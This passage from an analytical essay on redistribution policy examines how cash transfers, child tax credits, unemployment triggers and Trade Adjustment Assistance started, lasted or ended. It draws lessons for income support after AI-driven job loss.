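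Feedback can also weaken a program if people lose time, money or dignity by taking part. For *The impact of self-reinforcing and self-undermining policy feedback on Mexican social policy*, Ramírez and Velázquez Leyer (2023) interviewed 20 women in the state of Puebla who had received Prospera. The women missed the money, the medicines and the friends they had made. But to keep their payments, they had had to attend clinic appointments and health workshops, sometimes at a day's notice, and some gave up wages to go. One recalled that doctors required each woman to bring at least three dogs for vaccination, so those without dogs had to borrow them from neighbors.

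When asked to weigh the program's burdens against its benefits, the women tended to prefer life without it. They also saw the payments as a gift the state could take back, not a right. Ramírez and Velázquez Leyer call the result policy apathy, in which recipients become indifferent to whether a benefit continues because its burdens cancel out its perceived value. The women objected to the health requirements and the officials who enforced them, but none complained about having to send their children to school.

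The interviews took place in a single community, three years after the program ended, and the researchers recruited the women through one another. Other recipients may have been angrier. Marquez-Padilla and colleagues cite newspaper reports of complaints and demonstrations in the spring of 2019, when many families had stopped receiving money. The protests were too weak to change the decision, whereas the same government's closure of childcare centers for poor mothers drew highly visible opposition.

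Apathy was probably not the only reason the program ended so easily. López Obrador had won by a wide margin and was concentrating power in the presidency. Mexico had never written the program into national law, and state governments had little part in running it, so few other politicians had a stake in its survival. The switch to new grants may also have confused families about what they were losing, since some payments began as others stopped.

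The evidence was much stronger in 2019 than in 2000, yet it did not protect the program. One weakness was that most of the findings on schooling came from the program's early years, because once payments reached poor families everywhere, researchers had few places left for comparison. The bigger difference was who held power. Fox's ministers were willing to listen to the economists who had designed and evaluated Progresa, while López Obrador fiercely criticized the governments that had employed them.

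Unconditional payments should create less resentment than Prospera did. Alaskans only have to fill in a form once a year to receive their dividend, which has lasted for more than four decades. Its many loyal recipients have kept the program going, but they have not been able to keep the dividend at its full size.

### Governments that had the money and paid no dividend

The programs that got started were funded without a new general tax, through oil royalties, a foreign trust fund, donors or the savings from an old subsidy. Most also had a determined official with the power to push the plan through, such as Hammond, Ahmadinejad or Levy. Existing delivery systems, such as schools and clinics in Mexico and bank accounts in Iran, also helped. They were less essential, since Alaska managed by setting up a small office to check who was a resident.

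These sources of money limited what the programs could pay. Alaska's dividend added about 3% to the average income in 2009. Iran's payment was much larger relative to what people lived on, but the government could not maintain its value for even six years. No program described here has replaced a typical wage for a large part of the population.

Studying only the places that paid would also be misleading. In 2004 the economists Nancy Birdsall and Arvind Subramanian proposed an oil dividend for Iraq, where oil provided nearly 90% of government revenue. Hammond thought Alaska's experience could help there, and some Iraqi and American officials supported the idea, but Iraq did not adopt it. Venezuela earned more than $600 billion from oil in the three decades after the mid-1970s without introducing a lasting dividend for all its citizens. Alaska is an obvious model for a public wealth fund financed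 by AI companies, but the Canadian province of Alberta set up an oil savings fund in the same year as Alaska did and pays no annual dividend.

National payments can also end soon after they start. Mongolia began paying all its citizens from mining revenue in 2010, after the main parties had competed to promise voters cash, and stopped in 2012. Even in Alaska, Hammond had promoted the idea of a dividend for about 15 years before the fund existed, and an earlier version that would have shared fishing revenue in the Bristol Bay region had failed. Under a less persistent governor, the state might well have created the fund without a dividend.

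That would not necessarily have been worse for residents. Norway's oil fund is far larger than Alaska's and pays no dividend. The government uses part of the fund's returns to help pay for public services and pensions, and it still collects an income tax.

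## What emergencies have produced: pandemic payments, depression and war

Hammond needed about 15 years to win a dividend for Alaskans. In March 2020, Congress approved cash for most American households two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The Senate voted 96 to 0. People who expect mass unemployment to force governments to redistribute can cite that vote, in which politicians who had never supported a basic income approved unconditional payments.

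### Cash for most of the country

The first law gave each adult $1,200 and each child under 17 $500. Congress added $600 per person at the end of the year and $1,400 in March 2021, so a couple with two young children received $11,400 in about a year. Nobody had to work, look for work or prove hardship to get the money. According to Brookings' *Lessons learned from Economic Impact Payments during COVID-19* (2022), the payments began to shrink only at incomes of $75,000 for a single person and $150,000 for a married couple.

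The Treasury made nearly 159 million payments in two and a half months, The Washington Times (2020) reported. It moved this fast partly by reusing procedures from the 2008 stimulus checks, according to The Fiscal Times' *US Sent $1.4 Billion to Dead People for Coronavirus Stimulus*. In its hurry, it skipped the usual check against death records for most of the payments. About 0.5% of the money sent out by then went to dead people, arguably an acceptable loss given the speed.

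According to the Government Accountability Office's *Stimulus Checks* (2022), direct payments in 2020 and 2021 totaled $931 billion, compared with $108 billion for the stimulus payments of 2008 and 2009. The 2020 and 2021 payments reached about 165 million Americans. The IRS had the most trouble reaching people who do not file tax returns, many of whom have very low incomes. In 2021 an inspector general identified as many as 10 million people who might have been owed money.

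Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and opened them to the self-employed. Most recipients got more than they had earned at work, so for a few months the United States replaced lost wages on a large scale, which neither the trials nor the oil dividends have done. The supplement expired at the end of July 2020. Congress restored half of it that winter, and it ended permanently in September 2021.

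The March 2021 law also turned the Child Tax Credit into something close to a basic income for children. It raised the yearly credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and it let parents with no earnings claim the full amount. From July to December the tax agency paid half the credit in monthly installments of up to $300 per child. These payments reached the families of about 84% of American children. Crandall-Hollick (2021), in *The Child Tax Credit*, calls the credit a "near-universal" benefit.

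Child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest level on record, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). These figures use the supplemental poverty measure, which is the best yardstick because it counts tax credits and benefits such as food stamps as income and subtracts taxes, medical bills and the costs of working. The Bureau estimates that the expansion of the child tax credit alone kept 2.1 million children out of poverty, assuming that no parent worked less because of it. Statisticians later found errors in the poverty thresholds, but *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that correcting them changes the overall rates by at most 0.3 percentage points and does not change the trend.

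### Brazil's emergency aid

Brazil acted about as fast as the United States with far less money. In April 2020 it began paying 600 reais a month (about $110) to informal workers, the unemployed and poor families, and twice that to single mothers. President Jair Bolsonaro's government had first proposed 200 reais, but Congress pushed for more. About 68 million people, a third of the population, received the money, many of them through a phone app because they were not in any welfare register.

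The government halved the payment in September, stopped it at the end of the year, and brought it back in April 2021 for fewer people and at a lower rate. The payment ended that October. Poverty had fallen to record lows in 2020 and rose again when the money stopped.

But Brazil's regular cash transfers ended up larger than before the pandemic. Bolsa Família, a conditional cash transfer, had paid about 14 million poor families an average of roughly 190 reais a month. In November 2021 Bolsonaro replaced it with a larger program under a new name, partly because the supreme court had ruled that the state had to carry out a 2004 basic income law, at least for the poor. The minimum was soon 400 reais per family. Bolsonaro raised it to 600 shortly before the 2022 election, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who won, had promised to keep it there. In 2023 Lula restored the old name, kept the 600 reais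 and added money for children. By then about 21 million families received the transfer.

Emergency aid therefore left Brazil with a much more generous program for the poor, although informal workers just above the poverty line lost everything they had gained. The part that lasted used an agency, a register and bank cards that had existed since 2003. Similarly, American cities changed existing letters far more readily than they created new ones. In Brazil, two presidential candidates also competed for the votes of people who had recently received 600 reais and noticed when the payments stopped.

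### How the monthly child payments ended

American parents noticed too, but the Child Tax Credit still reverted to its old form. The March 2021 law had expanded it for only one year, which kept the official cost down. Many Democrats expected that once families relied on the payments, no one would dare end them.

The Biden administration proposed extending most of the expansion through 2025 and permanently letting the poorest families claim the full credit. In September 2021 a House committee approved an extension of that length, as *The Child Tax Credit Under the House Ways and Means Committee* (2021) describes. By November, when the House passed Build Back Better, President Biden's large social and climate bill, Democrats had cut the extension to one more year to limit the bill's cost, but they kept the permanent change for the poorest families.

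The Senate was split 50–50 and no Republican planned to vote for the bill, so it needed every Democrat's vote. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, came out against it on December 19, four days after the last monthly payment went out. He worried about the bill's cost and about inflation, according to NPR's *The expanded child tax credit expires Friday after Congress failed to renew* (2021), which also repeated a report that he privately feared parents would spend the money on drugs. His worry about inflation had some basis, since consumer prices had risen 6.8% in the year to November. Manchin also objected to the bill's energy provisions, and it might have failed even without the child credit. But Fortune (2022) reported that he opposed extending the monthly payments, in addition to opposing the bill's size.

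In February 2022 Manchin signaled that he might accept a renewal with narrower eligibility and a work requirement, according to Facing South (2022). Antipoverty groups opposed both conditions, and the talks ended without an agreement. The credit returned to $2,000, paid once a year, with less or nothing for parents who earned very little.

Both of Manchin's objections had some basis. The Fulcrum put the cost of a permanent expansion at around $1.6 trillion, and much of the money went to families who were not poor. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026), which Congress ordered, covers both this credit and a related one for low-paid workers. Don Moynihan's *What have we learned about child poverty in America?* reports that only 6% of federal spending on the two credits in 2021 went to children below the poverty line, while more than half went to families with incomes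 at least twice the poverty line. Supporters of universal benefits would answer that the wide reach was meant to give the middle class a reason to defend the credit.

Researchers saw no drop in parents' employment in 2021, but this is weak evidence about a permanent credit, because few parents would quit a job for six monthly payments that might not continue. The Fulcrum acknowledges that a lasting credit could modestly reduce employment, but still recommends that Congress consider one.

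Families did not protect the payments as expected, even though the expanded credit was helping more than 90% of the children in Manchin's own state, by one estimate that Indiana University cites. Six months was probably too short for parents to organize, or even to know whether the money was a new right or one more pandemic check.

Child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, more than double the rate of the year before. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty Measure That Includes Government Assistance Increased to 12.4% in 2022* (2023) reports over 5 million more poor children and attributes the overall rise in poverty largely to the end of the stimulus payments and tax credits. The enlarged child credit had kept 2.1 million children above the poverty line, so its end probably explains less than half of the increase, and the end of the stimulus checks explains much of the rest. The number of poor children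 fell from 9.3 million in 2019 to 3.8 million in 2021, then rose to 9.0 million in 2022, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The end of key U.S. public assistance measures pushed millions of people*.

The rate has not come down since. It was 13.4% in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). Accounting Today's *State child tax credits held down kids poverty rates, study shows* reports that twelve states created or enlarged refundable credits after the federal one expired. Congress raised the federal maximum to $2,200 in 2025 but did not restore the full credit for the poorest. In September 2026, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *To Strengthen Economic Security, Policymakers Should Expand the Child Tax Credit* counted 19 million children whose families still earn too little to get the full credit.

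### A Spanish benefit that stayed

Spain's national minimum income, which the Barcelona trial probably did little to bring about, began in May 2020 and is still in force. The two coalition parties had agreed on a minimum income before the pandemic, and the emergency let them introduce it months or years earlier. No one in parliament voted against the decree that created it.

The government wrote the benefit into law without an end date and gave it to the social security agency to run, so opponents would have had to pass a repeal to end it. In the United States, supporters of the child credit had to win a new vote within nine months to keep it. Whether a benefit would continue without a new vote probably mattered more than any difference in public opinion. Britain, like the United States, made its increase temporary when it added £20 a week to Universal Credit in 2020. Ministers could therefore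 end the increase in October 2021 by letting it lapse, despite protests from their own party.

Spain's program also costs far less than the American credit because it pays only poor households. A permanent law guaranteed that the program would last beyond its first winter, but the program reaches too few of these households. The country's independent fiscal authority has found year after year that more than half of the households entitled to the benefit do not apply.

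### Six years from the crash to the Social Security Act

The Great Depression is the usual example of an economic disaster that produced lasting redistribution in the United States. The stock market crashed in October 1929, and by 1933 about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. Franklin Roosevelt took office that March and began emergency relief within months, but he did not appoint a committee to design a permanent system until June 1934. The Social Security Act became law in August 1935, nearly six years after the crash.

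The act created pensions for retired workers, financed by a payroll tax, and a national framework for state unemployment insurance. It also gave states money, starting in 1936, to help elderly people and children in poverty. The insurance programs took longer. Most states paid their first unemployment benefits in 1938 or later, and the first monthly pension check went out in January 1940, more than ten years after the 1929 crash.

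Organized pressure helped. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, who had lost his job, proposed paying $200 a month to every American over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within 30 days. Townsend argued that this would free jobs for younger people and revive trade, much as some supporters of basic income argue today. About 10 million Americans were over 60, so the plan would have cost up to $24 billion a year, close to half of the national income. The plan was unaffordable, but supporters formed thousands of Townsend Clubs, with about two million members at their peak.

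Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labor secretary, recalled that the president thought Congress could not withstand this pressure unless it had a sound pension system to offer instead. The clubs made it politically risky for members of Congress to vote against old-age pensions, which probably helped pass the less popular parts of the bill. But the clubs can't have started the reform, because Roosevelt's committee was at work before most of them existed.

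Roosevelt had other advantages that few leaders have. After the 1934 elections, Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in each chamber. More than half of the states already had some kind of old-age pension law, and Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law, so the committee could work from models. The payroll tax gave contributors a claim to their pensions, and Roosevelt later said that with it in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." To pass the bill, its sponsors agreed to exclude farm and domestic workers, which left out most Black workers.

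Roosevelt's emergency measures did not last. The largest, a federal jobs program named the Works Progress Administration, employed more than three million people in 1938, and the government closed it in 1943, when war production had made it unnecessary. In Europe, some governments cut support during the slump. Britain reduced its unemployment benefit by 10% in 1931 and imposed a means test on the long-term unemployed, and Germany cut benefits repeatedly as unemployment climbed. Both governments were trying to balance their budgets. A depression increases the need for redistribution while shrinking the tax revenue that would pay for it, and governments have responded both by expanding support and by cutting it.

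### War and taxes on the rich

Redistribution on the scale that AI plans assume would also need large revenue from the people who profit. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses records from 20 countries over two centuries and finds that inequality was a poor predictor of when governments imposed steep taxes on high incomes and inheritances. Incomes and wealth were extremely unequal in Europe before 1914, when top tax rates were very low, and the growth of inequality since the 1980s has not brought high rates back.

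Mass war was a much better predictor. The top US income tax rate was 7% in 1915 and 77% in 1918. Other countries that put a large part of their population in uniform during the First World War also raised their top rates steeply, while countries that stayed out, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, raised theirs far less.

Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to an argument about fairness. When the state drafts young men, many of them poor, and factory owners profit from war orders, people can argue that the rich owe something in return for a sacrifice they did not share. Politicians of the time called this the conscription of wealth. The argument weakened as the generation that had fought grew old, and most countries cut their top rates sharply from the 1970s and 1980s onward. Scheve and Stasavage do not expect another war to revive it, because modern armies are small and professional.

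A simpler explanation, that governments needed money for war and took it from those who had it, can't be complete, because a government short of money can tax everyone, and the warring states raised rates on the rich by much more than on others. The evidence still rests heavily on two world wars, which also brought wider voting rights, stronger unions and fear of revolution. Scheve and Stasavage adjust for voting rights and left-wing governments in their comparisons, but no statistical method can fully separate the effects of changes that arrived in the same few years.

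Wartime taxes also paid for armies first. Hardship and inequality have seldom been enough by themselves to bring about such taxes, so supporters of taxing AI profits to help displaced workers would need an argument about compensation that most voters accept. They could argue, for instance, that the companies grew rich by using everyone's writing and then eliminated the writers' jobs.

### Benefits that are supposed to start by themselves

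Governments could avoid the long wait for legislation by passing automatic triggers in advance, which start or enlarge payments when a statistic passes a threshold. The United States has had one since 1970. Regular unemployment insurance lasts 26 weeks in most states, and the Extended Benefits program adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is unusually high.

Bell, Hedin and colleagues explain in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* that a state can qualify for extended benefits through either of two statistics. The insured rate is the share of covered workers claiming regular unemployment benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The total rate is the ordinary unemployment rate from household surveys, averaged over three months. Most thresholds also require the rate to be clearly higher than in recent years.

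| Statistic | Threshold | Compared with the same period in earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate (all states) | 5% | At least 120% of the average of the last two years | 13 |
| Insured rate (state option) | 6% | No comparison | 13 |
| Total rate (state option) | 6.5% | At least 110% of either of the last two years | 13 |
| Total rate (state option) | 8% | At least 110% of either of the last two years | 20 |

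States and the federal government normally split the cost, which gives states a reason not to adopt the options. Only ten states had chosen the total rate option before the pandemic. About half had adopted it by early 2021, after Congress offered to pay the full cost.

The insured rate is seriously flawed because, since 1980, it has left out people who have used up their regular benefits and moved on to an extension. In a long slump, more and more of the unemployed are on extensions, so the rate falls and the program may end while people still need it. Minnesota's Extended Benefits stopped in December 2020 because the insured rate had dropped to 4.8%. The rate including everyone on extensions was 7.4% and rising. Between the fall of 2020 and April 2021, 33 states and territories lost the program this way, and it had been paying more than 300,000 people.

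In milder recessions the program has often failed to start. It took effect in only a minority of states in the early 1990s and in even fewer after 2001. Since the automatic program began, Congress has therefore passed seven special extensions, in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. The 1991 and 2002 laws came after the recessions had officially ended.

Special laws also expire. The program that Congress created in 2008 lapsed five times before it ended in 2013. Pandemic benefits lapsed for only days in December 2020, but about 185,000 Californians who had run out of benefits could not claim again until March, because the state had to update its old computer systems.

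The comparison with earlier years causes a different problem, as it did in California in 2012. The state had qualified since March 2009 through its total unemployment rate. In May 2012 that rate was 10.9%, far above the 8% needed for 20 extra weeks, but it also had to be at least 110% of the rate in the same months of an earlier year. Congress had temporarily allowed states to look back three years, so California needed a rate of about 9.9% or less in 2009, 2010 or 2011. Its rate had been higher in all three years, so the extra weeks ended and nearly 100,000 people stopped receiving them.

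California did not qualify under the 6% option, which requires no comparison with earlier years, because its insured unemployment rate was only 3.9%. Counting people on benefit extensions would have raised the rate to about 7.6%, and Bell and colleagues calculate that the program would then have continued until about September.

The comparison is intended to reserve the extra weeks for downturns and to prevent a state with permanently high unemployment from drawing on federal money forever. But AI transition plans are meant to address permanently high unemployment. If automation raised a state's rate from 4% to 12% and it stayed there, the state would qualify at first. Two years later it would need a rate of 13.2% to qualify, and the extra weeks would stop even though no jobs had returned.

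Food stamps need no such threshold, because people qualify as soon as their own income falls low enough. A negative income tax would work the same way, so its designers would not have to guess which statistic will show the damage.

### How job loss from AI could differ from a pandemic

The rise in US unemployment from 3.5% to almost 15% between February and April 2020 was obvious. AI may raise unemployment far more slowly. If it added half a percentage point a year to a state's unemployment rate, starting from today's 4%, the rate would take five years to reach 6.5%, the lowest threshold for the total rate. The insured rate might respond even later, because it leaves out graduates who never get a first job.

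Job losses from AI may also be uneven. In 2020 nearly every member of Congress represented people who had just lost their jobs. Losses confined to customer service centers or junior office jobs would leave many places almost untouched for years, and senators representing those places could block a bill in a closely divided Senate, as Manchin did.

People were also unusually willing to help in 2020 because the unemployed had plainly done nothing wrong. Governments had ordered restaurants and shops to close, so paying the waiters was fair compensation, similar to the compensation Scheve and Stasavage describe in wartime. Politicians can more easily tell a laid-off accountant to retrain, especially while the cause of the layoff is in dispute. If voters blame AI companies and support taxing them, that could help too, but it would be a fight between interests, without the near-unanimity of March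 2020.

The hardest difference to overcome may be that the pandemic was expected to end. Congress could borrow for the payments because they were temporary. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than three times what the government sent out in direct payments in 2020 and 2021 combined. Those payments would have to continue, and no government would borrow that much indefinitely.

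A slow change does allow time to prepare. Spain could act in weeks because its coalition had already agreed on a minimum income, and Roosevelt's committee had the state pension laws to learn from. But displacement could also come suddenly, given how fast AI is improving, or companies could do most of their automating in the next recession, as Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects. Congress would then probably respond quickly with checks and longer unemployment benefits. If it set them to expire when the recession was over, as it did in 2020, they would end while many of the jobs were still gone.

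## What workers displaced by trade and automation received

Job losses from imports and robots are closer than pandemic job losses to what AI transition plans expect. They built up over years, people disagreed about the cause, and many of the jobs never came back. If displacement were enough to cause redistribution, American factory towns should have received large, lasting payments after 1990.

### What exposed areas lost and received

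In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied the China trade shock, the surge of Chinese exports that followed the country's market reforms. They divided the United States into 722 local labor markets and compared those that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less.

An area's exposure depended on its industries. If yearly furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion and an area has 5% of the country's furniture workers, the method assigns $50 million of that growth to the area. That is $1,000 per worker if 50,000 people work there. On average, exposure rose by about $1,900 per worker per decade.

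Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more furniture, which would not hurt the industry. The economists therefore used only the part of the growth they could predict from Chinese sales of the same goods to other rich countries. This could mislead if demand had changed in all rich countries at once, but methods with weaker assumptions gave similar results. Because the study compares areas, it can't show how trade affected the whole country.

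Each additional $1,000 of exposure per worker changed yearly incomes and benefits by these amounts between 1990 and 2007:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries, per working-age adult | −$549 |
| Total household income, per working-age adult | −$493 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +$58 |
| of which medical benefits | +$18 |
| retirement benefits | +$10 |
| disability insurance | +$8.40 |
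| food stamps, welfare and similar aid | +$7.20 |
| education and training aid | +$3.70 |
| unemployment benefits | +$3.40 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.23 |

About two-thirds of residents are of working age, so $58 per resident is nearly $90 per working-age adult, or about a sixth of the lost wages. Hanson has given a similar figure, about 15% of lost income, according to the public broadcaster GPB.

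Medical, retirement and disability benefits made up nearly two-thirds of the increase, although the medical estimate is imprecise. Disability insurance rose by more than 30 times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Congress had created for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Most people who go onto disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die, so it gave some displaced workers a lasting income, but only if they could show they were unable to work.

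Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but incomes in exposed areas still lagged in 2019. Government transfers to these areas also stayed higher, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, while aid for poor households hardly responded. Few people left for better labor markets, apart from immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39.

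*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) found that by 2013 growth in other sectors had made up for the factory jobs lost in exposed areas. But the new jobs were mostly in low-paid services, and they went largely to young people, women and immigrants. Few of the people who had worked in the factories in 2000 moved into them, so a government that looked only at local employment figures would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

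Robots had similar effects on a smaller scale. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that, in a given area, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people employed by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4%. People displaced by robots could use general unemployment and training programs but had no program specifically for them.

### Who got Trade Adjustment Assistance

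Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began in 1962, when President John F. Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and argued that people hurt by imports should not bear the full burden of a national policy. In recent years it paid for workers' retraining and supplemented their regular unemployment benefits while they trained, for up to 130 weeks in all. It was generous to those it reached. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, put its training spending at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 in the general federal program for dislocated workers.

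Before anyone could get these benefits, a group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency had to file a petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023), the Labor Department then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. If it approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant within a set period could apply.

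Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reports that petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 8.2 million workers between 1974 and 2016, and that the Department of Labor approved about 63% of them. He cites an estimate that only 25 to 45% of workers offered the benefits used them. These rates imply that 16 to 28% of the workers covered by petitions received help. Workers whose layoffs never led to a petition received nothing from the program.

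Trade Adjustment Assistance served about 200,000 people in 2010, when nearly 15 million Americans were unemployed, and spent less than $1 billion that year, according to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). By 2021 it had only 21,286 participants.

### Whether the help worked

The program was small, but it appears to have helped the people who used it. Some Labor Department investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and Hyman used this difference to measure the effect of training. Whether a group of workers got a lenient investigator was close to chance, so he could compare otherwise similar people. Among about 300,000 displaced workers, he estimates that those who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in income during the course but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years.

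The yearly gains shrank to nothing over those ten years, which Hyman attributes to the new skills becoming obsolete. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs that trainees most often aimed for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, all vulnerable to software. An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found little benefit from TAA, but it followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 and left training during the Great Recession.

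TAA also offered wage insurance, which replaced part of the pay workers lost when they took a lower-paying job. A worker aged 50 or over whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 received half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

Hyman and colleagues compared workers just over 50 with workers just under 50. Access to disability insurance also becomes easier at 50, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same age groups among workers whose petitions the department had rejected. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, and they earned over $18,000 more in four years, not counting the subsidy. The program more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. *Wage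 Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of workers in Virginia, found that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

These results are better than those of most retraining programs, but wage insurance and retraining both depend on jobs being available. Workers with wage insurance earned more mainly because they returned to work sooner. If there were fewer and fewer jobs, some of their gain would come at the expense of other applicants, and people who found no work would get no subsidy. Wage insurance would therefore be useful if AI pushed people into lower-paid jobs, but of little use if the jobs ran out.

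### How the program ended

In the past, Congress renewed TAA together with laws that expanded trade. The last renewal, in 2015, accompanied a law that made it easier for the president to negotiate trade agreements. Under that renewal, service workers lost their eligibility in July 2021, and TAA stopped accepting new workers a year later. The House passed an extension twice, first in Build Back Better, which would also have continued the monthly child payments, and then in a bill on industrial competitiveness. The Senate passed neither extension.

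Petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance continued to arrive after the program was terminated. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) lists 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that officials may not investigate. The workers include groups at Google, Intuit and Wells Fargo, as well as at sawmills and car-parts plants. The U.S. House's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) would revive the program, but in September 2026 the department still stated in a notice that it could not accept new petitions. Congress provided $50.3 million for people already in the program in fiscal year 2026, and the department requested $28.8 million for 2027.

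TAA's supporters had accepted freer trade in exchange for help for displaced workers. By 2022 neither party was pushing for major new trade agreements, so they had little to bargain with. The program also had few recipients to defend it. Social Security and disability insurance, which did far more for exposed areas, did not need renewal, unlike TAA.

### The trouble with proving a cause

A program that compensates people for one kind of job loss has to distinguish it from others. But a plant may close because of imports, new machines, falling demand and poor management all at once. Hyman and colleagues note that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade and automation. Investigators could subpoena confidential company records.

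The test also left out many people whom imports hurt indirectly. When a furniture factory closes, local restaurants lose customers and former factory workers compete for the remaining jobs. Autor and colleagues found that each $1,000 of import exposure lowered wages outside manufacturing by about 0.8%. From 2002 the program covered workers at the suppliers and business customers of affected companies, but a waiter who lost work because a nearby factory closed still did not qualify.

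Many eligible workers never enrolled, perhaps because they did not know about the program, needed a job immediately or did not want to return to a classroom. Even if workers had not had to prove why they lost their jobs, a program with the same training requirement might still have reached only a minority.

Aid for losses "caused by AI" would face a harder version of this problem. No agency records the tasks that companies hand over to software the way customs officials record imports. Employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or hide AI's role if admitting it leads to a tax. A translator may lose clients who switch to AI without telling her, and a graduate who never gets a first job has no former employer to name in a petition. Economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about how much of the fall in junior employment is due to AI, so a caseworker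 could hardly settle the question for one applicant.

The obvious alternative is a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason," which the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends. Senate Democrats took this approach in October 2026 with the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), although they presented it as preparation for AI. The bill would improve the triggers for extended unemployment benefits, have the federal government pay their full cost and add a "transition wage" for people who retrain. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). If unemployment rose half a point a year, it would take nine years to reach that level. Many of the other recent bills on AI and jobs focus on training, according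 to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

A program that helps unemployed people regardless of why they lost their jobs costs more than one limited to a particular cause. It also gives up the argument that made TAA attractive to Kennedy, that the country owes something to people who lose from a policy that benefits everyone else. A government could keep that argument without having to determine why each person lost their job if it taxed AI companies to pay for benefits open to all unemployed people.

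When China and other countries retaliated against President Donald Trump's tariffs in 2018, the Agriculture Department paid American farmers about $23 billion over two years. That is more than twice the $9.2 billion that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent on displaced workers between 2009 and 2022. Farmers did not have to prove individual losses, because the department set standard rates for affected crops and later for each county. The department already had the power to borrow the money and a network of local offices to distribute it. Farmers were also well organized and could blame a particular government decision.

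### How exposed voters responded

In the United States, areas exposed to Chinese competition mostly moved away from politicians who promised more redistribution. Autor and colleagues report that voters there increasingly chose right-wing Republicans, in many cases over moderate Democrats. In Europe, exposed areas moved toward nationalist parties.

The political response to trade losses varied by place and period. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that trade-exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a minority majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The paper describes its evidence as strong but not definitive. Brookings slides (2021) on the economists' later work also place the shift to the right in harder-hit white areas. *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence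 US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues) found that exposed counties moved toward Democrats in the early 2000s, when Democrats in Congress were more likely to support economic aid and limits on imports. Economic loss seems to have made voters more open to whichever party offered a convincing response, and Republicans later did so more successfully.

Research on automation has found a similar pattern. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) combined election surveys from 13 western European countries with data on robot adoption. People whose characteristics made them more likely to work in jobs that robots could take over were more likely to vote for radical-right parties and less satisfied with their governments and with democracy.

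People at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution. In *Automation and the Welfare State*, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 and found that workers in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more likely to agree that the government should reduce income differences. The link was stronger among people with higher incomes, who have more to lose. Thewissen and Rueda see this as a demand for insurance against losing a good wage.

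Voters choose a whole package of policies, while a survey question about income differences covers only one. A machine operator may want better benefits and still vote for a radical-right party because of its position on immigration. Some such parties also promise to defend pensions and benefits for native-born citizens, so a vote for them is not always a vote against redistribution. But these parties often want to exclude immigrants from benefits, and few make higher taxes on the rich a priority.

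Voters may also blame the wrong cause. In their review of this research, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) consider it increasingly well established that routine workers have lost the most from recent technology and disproportionately support populist parties. They think the reasons are less well understood. One possibility is that people who lose out to technology blame immigration or trade, which politicians discuss far more often than technology. Technology has also created many winners, who tend to support the existing order.

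Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) found in *Help for the Heartland?* that Trump's tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not increase employment in the industries they protected, but residents of protected areas still became more likely to vote for his re-election. These voters may have valued a president taking their side, or expected the jobs to come later. Politicians who face AI displacement might likewise gain more from promising to restrict the technology or protect particular occupations than from a cash program.

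### Countries that were better prepared

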